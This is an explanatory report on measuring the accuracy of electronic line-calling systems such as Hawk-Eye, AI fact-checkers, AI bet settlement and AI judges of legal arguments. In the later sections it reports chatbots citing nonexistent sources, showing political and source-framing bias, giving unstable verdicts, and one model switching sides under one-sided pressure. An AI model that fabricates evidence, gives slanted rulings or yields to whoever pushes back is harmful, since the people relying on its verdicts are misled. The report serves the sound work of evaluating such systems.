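Hawk-Eye has not published the full distribution of its errors, so the following calculation is only an illustration. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average error, or 2.8 mm. A call is wrong if the error is towards the edge of the line and larger than the ball's distance from that edge. For a ball 3 mm from the edge, the error would have to be more than about 1.1 standard deviations in that direction, which would happen 14% of the time.

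Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?* reports that Hawk-Eye responded to this kind of calculation by saying its errors are not normally distributed. The table therefore repeats the calculation for two other distributions with the same 2.2 mm average error. In the first, errors are evenly distributed between 0 and 4.4 mm. In the second, a double exponential, both small and very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

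| Ball's distance from the edge | Chance of a wrong call, normal errors | Errors never above 4.4 mm | More small errors and more very large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| 3 mm | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| 5 mm | 3.5% | 0% | 5% |
| 10 mm | 0.01% | 0% | 0.5% |

The company's objection makes little difference to the closest balls here, but it matters a good deal at 5 mm and beyond. At those distances the answer depends on how common large errors are, which could be determined only from the company's data.

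Players see the measured distance, which can differ from the true one. If balls are equally likely to land anywhere near the line, the same percentages give the chance that a ball shown at a given distance from the line actually landed on the other side. With normally distributed errors, a ball shown as 1 mm in has a 36% chance of having been out.

If balls land evenly across a strip on both sides of the edge, and the errors are similar throughout, the share of wrong calls is the average error divided by the width of the strip, whatever the shape of the error distribution. With an average error of 2.2 mm, that is 1.1% for balls within 100 mm of the edge (2.2 divided by 200) and 5.5% for balls within 20 mm (2.2 divided by 40).

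The accuracy of a hundredth of an inch that baseball commissioner Rob Manfred cited in 2024 is 0.25 mm, about a ninth of the average error claimed in tennis. Measuring a ball in flight may well be easier than reconstructing a bounce, but such a large difference needs a published test to support it.

### How accurate people are

Human officials do much worse on close balls. Before professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye reviews, umpires got 11.6% of serves and 15.6% of other shots wrong when the ball landed within 100 mm of a line, according to *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024). Within 20 mm, they got 25.7% of serves and 40% of other shots wrong. The estimates above for a system with a 2.2 mm average error were 1.1% within 100 mm and 5.5% within 20 mm. The study treated Hawk-Eye's tracking as the truth, so some of the errors it attributed to umpires were probably Hawk-Eye's,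 but that can't explain most of the difference.

Challenges give a less direct measure of officials' accuracy. Tennis players won 39.3% of the 1,473 challenges they made in 2006 and 2007, according to *From prediction to execution*, a review of AI in badminton. Players choose which calls to challenge, so this figure is not the officials' error rate. The psychologist George Mather fitted a model of human perception to these challenges, and it put the officials' error rate at about 8% for balls within 100 mm of a line. He also found that line judges were more accurate than players, and that baselines and service lines were harder to judge than sidelines, according to the University of Sussex's *Science uncovers the ins and outs of tennis line calls* (2008).

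Researchers disagree about whether officials' errors are biased in one direction. In laboratory experiments, people tend to see a moving object slightly ahead of its real position, which would make a ball that clipped the baseline look long. Mather found no sign of this in his data. Whitney, Wurnitsch and colleagues (2008), in *Perceptual mislocalization of bouncing balls by professional tennis referees*, found it at Wimbledon in 2007. *In game of tennis, seeing isn't always believing* (2008) explains that referees were more likely to be wrong when they called a ball out than when they called it in. If Whitney and colleagues are right, replacing line judges removes a bias as well as random mistakes, and some shots that used to lose points will now win them.

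Players' challenges reversed 5,686 plate umpires' calls in 2026, or about 2.3 per game over a 2,430-game season. The true number of mistakes must be higher, since players let some go and teams run out of challenges. Early in the season, pitchers and catchers won 57% of their challenges and batters won 45%, which shows who is better at spotting mistakes. Measuring how often umpires make them would require checking every pitch the batter didn't swing at.

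### How tennis approves a system

When the ITF tested Hawk-Eye in 2004, it put a camera about 1 cm above the court at each of four locations and took 2,000 pictures a second. Machines fired balls at the lines at 30 to 50 metres per second. The ITF's *Line Calling* (2021) gives the uncertainty in the ITF's own readings as ±0.9 mm. With that uncertainty, the ITF could detect an error of 5 mm but could not tell whether a ball was in by half a millimetre.

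Systems now compete for three grades. The ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025) says that Gold is for elite events such as the Grand Slams and the main tours, and Silver is for second-tier international events. These are the minimum standards in the 2026 rules:

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls within 25 mm of the edge | 100%, except within 5 mm | 80% | 75% on lines running the length of the court, 65% on lines across it |
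| Correct calls from 25 to 100 mm | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Missed or clearly wrong calls in live use | 1 per 12 hours | 1 per 6 hours | 1 per 4 hours |

A Gold system's average error on any line must also be 5 mm or less, and no single error may exceed 10 mm. The exception within 5 mm allows some wrong calls. The ITF told Collins and Evans that if a ball landed 4 mm out and the system put it 2 mm in, the wrong call would be acceptable because the measurement was off by only 6 mm. They also learned that a full evaluation used at least 80 bounces, and normally 100 to 120, of which about a tenth landed within 5 mm of the line. A system's approval might therefore rest on only a dozen or so of the bounces that players are most likely to argue about, and wrong calls on those are mostly allowed.

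Hawkins has said that Hawk-Eye made the right call every time in tests. It could still have a high error rate on the closest balls if "right" means within the test's tolerance. In the illustration with normally distributed errors, about one in five calls on balls within 5 mm of the edge would be wrong, yet the system would usually pass the test.

The ITF tests line-calling systems by firing balls at lines. For a Gold rating, a system must also work in practice matches, then in a tournament where it runs silently alongside the officials, and then in a live tournament with line umpires as a backup. Clay and grass require separate tests. The ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* lists four Gold systems (Hawk-Eye, Foxtenn, IMG Arena's and Bolt6's), two Silver ones and no Bronze ones.

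The Bronze standard is low enough that a system could meet it while getting 35% of close baseline calls and 15% of easier ones wrong. That is arguably no better than professional umpires did without help. Such a system may still be an improvement for matches in which the players call their own lines.

After approval, checks at tournaments are less strict than the original test. The company fires 30 balls at three locations while an official supervises. For a Gold system, the score is calculated by adding the average error in millimetres, the number of errors above 10 mm, and the number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance, then dividing the total by the square root of the number of shots and multiplying by ten. A score below 10 passes. With 30 shots, a system with an average error of 2.2 mm could make three wrong calls outside the tolerance and still score 9.5, if no error exceeded 10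 mm. The test balls also travel at 80 to 120 km/h, slower than the serves in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, which averaged 150 km/h.

Officials also log faults during each tournament, and a system with three unresolved "strikes" loses its classification. But the ITF guarantees nothing to users and strongly recommends that they test a system at their own venue.

The ITF also approves devices as "player analysis technology", which means that players may use them under the rules of tennis, for example to record their shots. This approval can mislead buyers. The ITF's *PAT Approval report* on the PlayReplay system states that the approval does not establish the accuracy of the system's in and out calls, for which PlayReplay has a separate Silver classification.

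### Should the screen show the uncertainty?

In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Rafael Nadal hit a ball that looked long to Roger Federer and apparently to the umpire too. Hawk-Eye showed it 1 mm in. The company later said that it could not prove this conclusively, but that 1 mm in was likely. If the system's errors were normally distributed with the 3.6 mm average the company reported at the time, there was about a 41% chance that the ball was out.

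Collins and Evans accepted the use of Hawk-Eye, which they thought was probably better than a human umpire in most circumstances, but they objected to its animation because viewers could easily mistake a calculated picture for a recording of what happened. They wanted replays to show error bars or a stated level of confidence, and to carry a "health warning" that the picture was a simulation. Collins later suggested showing something like a spinning coin when a ball was very close.

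The replies largely accepted that the system makes errors. Hawkins called the questioning of Hawk-Eye's accuracy "poor journalism", but he also said that the company didn't claim to get every call right (Lippe and Kerschbaumer, 2008, *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect*). He added that no system could have zero error, partly because choosing the exact moment of first contact in the test footage is slightly subjective. Stuart Miller of the ITF agreed that every measuring device has some error, but doubted that tennis should use Hawk-Eye to teach the public about it.

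Miller's point is reasonable, since a tournament's job is to settle points, but Collins and Evans were also asking for information that players and tournaments need. Collins says the ITF and the International Cricket Council refused to give him their test data, and that people told him the information was commercially sensitive. A company may have good reasons to protect its software, but it could publish a list of errors without revealing how the software works. The request for error bars on every replay is harder to meet because, as Collins has acknowledged, nobody has made enough measurements to draw them accurately for every kind of shot.

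Collins and Evans also proposed that machines should copy people's systematic errors and remove only the random ones. Under this proposal, Nadal's ball should be called out if everyone would have seen it as out, even if it touched the line by a millimetre. Baseball did something similar when it chose a strike zone that matched what people expected to see. The idea is less attractive in tennis because the rule is already clear, the correction would have to vary with the speed of the ball, and players would find it hard to understand why a ball that touched the line was out.

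### Cricket's "umpire's call"

Cricket uses the same technology but leaves some of the close decisions to the umpire. A batter can be out "leg before wicket" if his leg stops a ball that would have hit the stumps, the three upright sticks behind him. Cameras can't record the path the ball would have taken, so Hawk-Eye has to project it. The umpire decides first, and a team may then ask for a review. If the projection shows some but less than half of the ball hitting the stumps, the umpire's decision stands, so the same projection can leave one batter out and another not out.

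A second paper by Collins and Evans, from 2012, argues that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly, according to Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*. Cricket's rule shows viewers that the projection is uncertain, but its margin of half a ball, about 36 mm, is wider than measurement error alone would justify. Hawkins said in 2006 that projections were usually accurate to within 5 mm, and to within 20 mm even in difficult cases.

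The rest of the margin is there to keep the game close to how people have played it. Umpires traditionally give the batter the benefit of the doubt, and some people feared that taking every projection literally would produce many more dismissals and much shorter matches. Wisden reported Hawkins's view that cricket would not need umpire's call if the sport were starting from scratch.

The England captain Ben Stokes wanted to abolish the rule after a disputed decision in India, arguing, "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps." His argument is poor when the projection has the ball grazing a stump by 2 mm, because the ball may well have missed, but it is much better when almost half the ball is projected to hit. Cricket's rule-makers could meet most of his objection by narrowing the margin to match the measured error.

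Tennis can't simply copy the rule, because a tournament without line judges has no human call to fall back on. Collins and Evans suggested replaying very close points or always deciding them the same way.

### Why marks and replays can seem to contradict the system

The mark a ball leaves on clay can be larger than the area the ball touched, because the ball pushes particles into others that it never reached. A ball that was just out may therefore leave a mark that touches the line. That could explain why the umpire at the 2026 French Open ruled Fonseca's shot in when the Hawk-Eye pictures showed it out.

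On hard courts the error can go the other way. The ball may not press hard enough to leave a mark until after it first lands, so the mark can be smaller than the contact area and miss the part nearest the line. In Dubai in 2007, Nadal, his opponent Mikhail Youzhny and the umpire all thought a mark showed that Youzhny's shot was out, but Hawk-Eye showed it touching the line. Chalk dust on grass can also mislead people, which is relevant to Jack Draper's complaint at Wimbledon in 2025 that the chalk contradicted some of the calls.

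Television replays may not show the bounce. A standard broadcast camera takes around 30 pictures a second, and a ball at 83 km/h, the average for shots other than serves in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, travels about 77 cm between them. Even a slower replay can mislead, because a skidding ball may touch the back of the line and leave the ground well beyond it, and viewers notice where it leaves the ground.

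Because of these effects, a mark or replay doesn't prove the system wrong, but the system could still be wrong. In Dubai, the discrepancy could plausibly have come from the missing part of the mark or from an ordinary tracking error. Only footage from an independent high-speed camera at that spot could have shown which it was.

### Figures a buyer should demand

1. The error on every test bounce, with its direction, and not just the average. The buyer can then count the errors above 5 mm and 10 mm and check whether they lean towards "in" or "out".
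2. The number of test bounces within 5 mm of the edge, and the share that the system called correctly with no tolerance. If about a fifth of those calls are wrong, a hundred bounces will measure the rate to within roughly 8 percentage points. Ten bounces will only measure it to within about 25.
3. Separate results for each surface, type of line, speed of shot and kind of lighting that the buyer will have.
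4. The uncertainty of the reference camera, and the name of whoever ran the test.
5. Missed and clearly wrong calls per hour of live play, including those caused by operators.
6. Results from the buyer's own venue after installation, and again after any change to the cameras or software.
7. The error rate of the officials the system would replace, on the same bounces.
8. For baseball, the tracking error at each edge of the zone and the error in players' measured heights. If the height error is larger, better cameras won't help much with pitches near the top of the zone.

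## Testing the accuracy of AI fact-checks and bet settlements

No instrument can show whether a post about a war is true in the way a fast camera can show where a tennis ball landed. Most tests of AI fact-checkers therefore compare the AI's verdict with a person's, and most tests of AI bet settlement compare it with the official payout. The scores are easy to misread because a correct AI verdict is counted as an error when the person or the payout is wrong.

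### How a language model reaches a verdict

To rule on a claim, a language model restates it as a question that evidence could answer. For a bet, this means working out what the rule requires. The model then writes search queries, reads the pages it finds, weighs them against one another and generates a verdict, usually with a short explanation. Some systems first look for an existing fact-check of the same claim, which *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes as a step in the usual sequence.

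Errors can occur at every step. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results for 1,189 bets on Kalshi and examined their mistakes. One bet was on whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. The rules were about words in the lyrics, but one model looked for a performer called Star and answered "No". Another bet was on whether Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. The search returned ten articles about the season's hosts, but none mentioned him, and all three models answered "No", although he did host.

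Outdated search results cause similar errors. For a bet on whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 during 2025, the search found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models treated the lack of later reports as evidence that the index had not passed that level, but it had. "Not enough evidence" would have been a good answer to both this bet and the Powell one, but the test allowed only "Yes" or "No" with a confidence score.

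A model may also rely on a bad source. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but it added a false story about King Charles and linked to fake news articles of a kind that Full Fact often debunks.

Chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist. In August 2026 the research group Just Facts checked 419 sources cited by four paid chatbots and found that 104 of the web pages did not exist and another 77 did not support the statement they were cited for, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*. *GauntletScore* (2026) notes that by November 2026 a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content. Even when a model has the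 right document, its verdict may go beyond it. In an October 2026 test of summarising supplied documents, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for adding things the document didn't support.

Searching seems to be the weakest step. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared fact-checking systems on four sets of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when evidence chosen by human annotators replaced the evidence from a search. On climate claims from social media, two older Llama 3.1 models were less accurate with keyword search results than with no evidence at all. A buyer should test the model together with the search tool it will use, since a good score for the model alone may mean very little.

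### Grok against professional fact-checkers

The largest study of AI fact-checks in public use is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which collected requests on X to Grok and to the bot of Perplexity, an AI search engine. The revised version, *Fact-checking using AI* (September 2026), counted 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3, which xAI has since replaced, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

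With 188 posts, the margin of error is around 7 percentage points, so the 1.4-point gap is too small to show a difference between Grok and the human fact-checkers. The first version of the study, from February 2026, did find a difference, but it used only 100 posts. Grok's agreement rate was 54.5% and Perplexity's was 57.7%, compared with 64.0% among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through the API, which developers use, did better than the public bot, so results from a test of Grok may not apply to the bot that people use on X.

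The first version also compared the two bots. They gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a post true and the other rated it false, so someone unhappy with one bot's verdict could sometimes get the opposite verdict from the other. Still, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs on average, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

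### Why agreement among people limits the test

Suppose two judges each get 80% of yes-or-no claims right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of claims (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on only 68%. More generally, if a person is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *m*, they agree with probability *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*).

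The table applies this formula to a single labeller who is right 80% of the time and to the majority verdict of three such labellers, which would be right 89.6% of the time.

| Machine's true accuracy | Agreement with one labeller | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 66% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

A perfect machine would score only 80% when graded against the single labeller's answers. The labeller's mistakes also shrink the score differences between machines, so a 10-point improvement in accuracy adds only 6 points to the score.

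Grok-3's 57.9% is roughly what one would expect from a fourth fact-checker of similar ability whose errors were independent of the others'. It therefore doesn't mean that Grok-3 was wrong 42% of the time. But a less accurate system could reach the same score if it repeated the fact-checkers' mistakes, for example because it relied on the same misleading news story.

Kota's results show how much shared errors can inflate agreement. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 were right on 82.4% and 81.2% of the bets. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 70% of the bets. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, so they agreed on about 91%. Someone who used one model to check the other would be much too confident in the answers.

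Agreement also depends on how many labels raters can choose from. Two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies for Wack and Warren into four categories (true, false, mixed or declined) and agreed on 84%. Among the replies that both labelled either true or false, they agreed on 99%. They were judging only what Grok had answered, which should be much easier than judging whether it was right. Renault and colleagues also allowed ratings between true and false, so many of the disagreements behind the 59.3% were probably over whether a post was misleading or false.

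### Newer tests of fact-checking

Several tests of more recent models use only false claims. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and thought the chatbots did surprisingly well. These tests are useful for checking whether chatbots repeat propaganda, but a chatbot that rejected every claim, including true ones, would pass them despite being a terrible judge of disputes.

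Tests that draw on fact-checkers' archives have a milder form of this problem. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true", whereas Grok rated as true about half of the posts that users questioned. A system that upheld 60% of true claims and rejected 95% of false ones would score 92% on a set with the archives' mix and about 78% on a set that was half true. It would miss 40% of true claims in both cases, but this would barely lower its score on the archives' mix, where few claims are true.

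Accuracy also depends on when the AI is asked. Grok is least accurate when political misinformation first appears and improves as experts comment on it, according to *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a conference paper from April 2026. To test for this, Full Fact began questioning Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in February 2026, just before it published a fact-check and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models it asked wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. All of them corrected this once the fact-check was online, but two Gemini models kept giving wrong answers about a fake photograph of Earth.

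An error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors without the total number of answers. Google objected that Full Fact had used old models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. The complaint about old models is fair, but the retest is weak evidence because Full Fact's articles were already online by then. OpenAI objected, more convincingly, that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts rather than the images themselves.

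A model tested on old claims may be recalling answers from its training. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on published reviews of health claims and acknowledges that both might have seen the reviews in training. It checked for this with ten recent claims, but says that was too few. Ten claims are too few for most purposes. In *Althea* (2026), ChatGPT with GPT-5 got all ten claims right, but a tool that is right 75% of the time would do the same in about one of every 18 such tests.

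Refusals can make a model look more accurate than it is. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, and the older model GPT-4o was the most accurate, with 73% of the claims it classified correct. But it declined to classify 43% of the claims, so it gave a correct verdict on only about 42% of the total. Declining may well be the right response to a claim that nobody can check, but it leaves the people in the dispute without a ruling.

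### Settling bets

Bets have an official result, so they are easier to score than posts. In Kota's test, each of the three models settled 81% to 82% of the Kalshi bets correctly. Answering "No" every time would have scored 59%. Pooling the models' answers improved the best score by only one percentage point. It is unclear which model was the third, because it is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Newer models have overtaken both.

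Accuracy varied widely by subject. The best single model in each subject got 95% of election bets and 92% of sports bets right, but only 76% of those on politics, 68% on cryptocurrency and 62% on companies. In an earlier test, which Kota describes, Chainlink Labs got 99.7% of sports bets and 84.3% of politics bets right with GPT-4o. That test included only bets with more than $100,000 in trading, which probably had plenty of news coverage, so accuracy is likely to be lower on obscure bets.

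Disputed bets are a harder test because the official result is open to argument. In an April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues compared five models with Polymarket's token holders on 259 disputed bets. They ran each model three times on every bet, took its majority answer, and recorded how often all three answers were the same.

| Model | Agreed with the token holders | Same answer in all three runs |
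|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The first column measures agreement with the token holders and the second measures steadiness, but neither measures correctness. A model that answered "No" to everything would be perfectly steady. The study doesn't report how often such a model would have agreed with the token holders, so it's hard to tell how impressive 89.6% agreement is. The search version of GPT-4o was much steadier than the ordinary version but agreed with the token holders less often.

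GPT-4o changed its answer between runs on more than a third of the bets, so whoever decided when to run it, or whether to run it again, could have changed who got paid. Wording and dates can also change the answer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the charity Full Fact in October 2026, tested leading chatbots on 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but some presented old policies as current, and the answers sometimes changed from one day to the next.

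The models in the Polymarket study may also have seen the result in their searches. Wen and colleagues told them to search only for information from before the vote, but the search engine could still have returned later articles. Kota's search tool filtered pages by date, which is safer, though it let in pages published up to a day after the bet was settled.

The models in the same study were poor at predicting disputes from the rules. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged only 34% of the disputed bets, along with about 20% of the others. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Half of the bets in this test were disputed, whereas *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes on Polymarket, or about 1%. At that rate, only about one in 60 of the bets Claude flagged would end in dispute.

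### Political slant

A judge is politically slanted if it makes more mistakes at one side's expense, which cannot be shown just by counting its rulings against each side. Renault and colleagues found that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and ordinary people had in earlier research. Either the judges were slanted or those posts contained more errors. Finding out which requires checking the accuracy of posts from both sides independently of the judges' ratings.

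To count chatbots' mistakes, Just Facts wrote 100 questions designed to lead them into falsehoods that it associated with the left or the right, on subjects such as immigration, abortion and climate change. ChatGPT answered 94% of the questions about right-wing falsehoods correctly and 75% of those about left-wing ones. The figures were 91% and 76% for Gemini, and 91% and 81% for Claude. Grok did better on left-wing falsehoods, answering 84% of those questions correctly and 73% of those about right-wing ones.

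At least one of the chatbots probably leans politically. All four faced the same questions, so difficulty alone can't easily explain why ChatGPT did 19 points better on one set than on the other while Grok did 11 points worse on that same set. The test can't show which chatbot leans, because nobody has established that the two sets were equally hard. The group wrote the questions itself, and its left-wing falsehoods may have been harder to spot.

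A cleaner method keeps the text the same and changes only its supposed author. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings of 4,800 statements from four models. When the author was hidden, the models mostly agreed with each other. When the researchers attributed a statement to "a person from China", all four rated it lower, including the Chinese model DeepSeek. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends asking every question twice, once with the source and once without. This is an easy precaution for a fact-check, although who made a claim is sometimes evidence about whether it's true.

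Other tests measure even-handedness in political discussion. Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" method gives a model matching requests from opposite sides and compares the replies. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used 3,240 new pairs to train a small model. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a grader places each reply on a five-point scale between a left-wing text and a right-wing one. Such scores are a poor guide to a judge's accuracy, because if one side's claim is false, the correct verdict will resemble the other side's text and a reply halfway between them will be wrong.

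Counting an AI fact-checker's verdicts can miss slant in its answers. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* that developers can tilt a chatbot through what it emphasises, the sources it cites and the persona it adopts. Two fact-checks could both answer "false" and leave readers with quite different ideas of how serious the falsehood was.

### A test protocol

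1. Draw the sample from the disputes that the system will actually face, including recent ones, and not from a fact-checking archive. Include enough true and false claims to measure both kinds of error. With 100 true claims and an accuracy of around 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points. Count several questions about the same event as one case, since Kota's 1,189 questions came from only 703 separate bets.
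2. Save the evidence that was available when the ruling was due, and block later pages with software. Also run the model without any evidence, to see how much it already knows or can guess from the wording.
3. Have at least three people label each case separately, without seeing the machine's verdict. Give them few labels, and make "not enough evidence" one of them.
4. Publish how often the labellers agreed. Where they disagreed, let them discuss the evidence and record their final answer, but report these cases separately. If they still can't agree, don't mark the machine right or wrong.
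5. Test the product that people will use, with its own search tool. Run every case at least three times, on different days and with the claim reworded, and report how often the verdict changed.
6. Report how many true claims the system rejected, how many false claims it upheld and how many cases it declined. Put the score from always giving the commonest answer beside them.
7. Break the results down by subject, and don't use the system for any subject in which it has too few test cases. A 92% record on sports is no reason to let it settle bets about companies.
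8. For political claims, have people from opposing sides agree on pairs that are equally hard and equally well documented, and compare both kinds of error for each side. Then swap the speakers' names and parties and see whether any verdicts change.
9. Open the sources it cites. Count the pages that don't exist separately from those that exist but don't support the verdict.
10. Repeat the test on fresh cases whenever the supplier changes the model, the search tool or the instructions.

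## Testing how an AI judge handles competing arguments

A judge has to be open to argument without simply favoring the better advocate. Asking the parties to write is pointless if nothing they write can change the ruling. But if the ruling goes to whoever writes best, the loser can fairly complain that the other side won because it had a better lawyer or chatbot, rather than a better case.

Argument matters most when competent people disagree about the right answer, so accuracy tests don't help much. A tester can instead change something that shouldn't matter, such as who wrote the submissions or which one comes first, and see whether the winner changes.

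### Measuring persuadability

Persuadability is how far a judge's decisions depend on who argued the case and not on the case itself. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured it by making pairs of advocates argue against each other many times, on randomly chosen sides. Each advocate gets the better side about equally often, so if advocacy made no difference, each would win about half the time. The score is the difference between the two advocates' wins, divided by twice the number of trials:

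*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The lowest possible score is 0, and the highest is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

A score of 0.25 means that swapping the advocates changed the winning party in at least half of the cases. Suppose the two advocates argue 100 cases twice, switching sides the second time, and the better one wins 150 of the 200 trials. Winning each case once would give that advocate only 100 wins, so the advocate must have won at least 50 cases from both sides. In each of those cases, the winning party changed when the advocates swapped. In general, the share of cases that change is at least twice the score.

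Very low scores are harder to interpret. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times before each judge, and 100 coin tosses rarely split exactly 50–50, so even a judge unaffected by advocacy would score about 0.04 on average.

Suttle and Lillis wanted hard questions, so they chose 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. A judge model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and had to name the winner. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model given different amounts of time to reason, in about 24,000 trials.

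All 20 judges were persuadable. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. With the larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, the range was 66% to 79%. Even at 66%, swapping the advocates would change the winner in about three cases out of ten.

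These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary disputes, since the researchers chose cases in which either answer was defensible. Fifteen cases is also a small sample, and newer models have replaced the leading ones tested. Most importantly, nobody gave the same arguments to human judges, who may well be just as persuadable. Suttle and Lillis don't propose a correct score, and they describe how much persuadability to accept as a political question.

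### A low score can mean firmness or confusion

A judge can get a low score because it forms its own view of the case and sticks to it, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, which leaves the better advocate with no advantage. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish between these two causes.

In one test, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In the other, they asked each judge to decide a case without any arguments, then showed it the facts again with a GPT-5.1 argument for the side it had rejected. The table gives the results for five of the judges. The Gemini row combines two versions because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study and the later tests used 3.1 Pro.

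| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Judge changed sides after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

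GPT-5 nano has the best score of the five judges in the first column, but that is because its rulings were inconsistent. Reversing the order changed its ruling 58% of the time, roughly as often as if it had tossed a coin for each one, and most one-sided arguments swayed it. Gemini's rulings changed little on any of the tests, so its low score probably does reflect firmness.

Across 20 judges, reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Only eight judges consistently favoured the first or second position, so most of the changes were due to instability rather than a correctable bias. Some of the changes would have happened without any reversal. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided cases without arguments, it gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so two runs of an identical prompt could disagree in up to 15% of cases. The 11% of trials in which it changed the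 winner after reversal may therefore have nothing to do with order. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to rerun the full case with the arguments in their original order.

The table leaves out a weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model changed sides 55% of the time when the one-sided argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision, compared with 11% when it saw the argument fresh. GPT-5.1 became slightly firmer in the same situation. So the ordinary test with two advocates is a poor guide to what happens when the loser can reply to the decision and the winner isn't there to answer.

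### Whether the judges responded to law or to style

A judge should be persuaded by better legal points rather than smoother prose. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways of separating these two influences on an AI judge, and the evidence weakly suggests that legal content plays some part.

In their most direct test, two copies of the same AI advocate argued against each other. One saw only the facts, while the other also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself, and the results aren't independent because they involved just two advocates and four judges. The summaries helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, had been missing good points.

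Persuadability was also higher on American cases than on Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models have probably been trained on much more American law, so Suttle and Lillis suggest they are better able to recognise a good American argument. But there were only five cases per country, so the American cases may simply have been more finely balanced.

Human experts were not a very useful standard. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, where guessing would have produced about 90 agreements. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did, so the AI judges were presumably responding to something the graduates didn't value.

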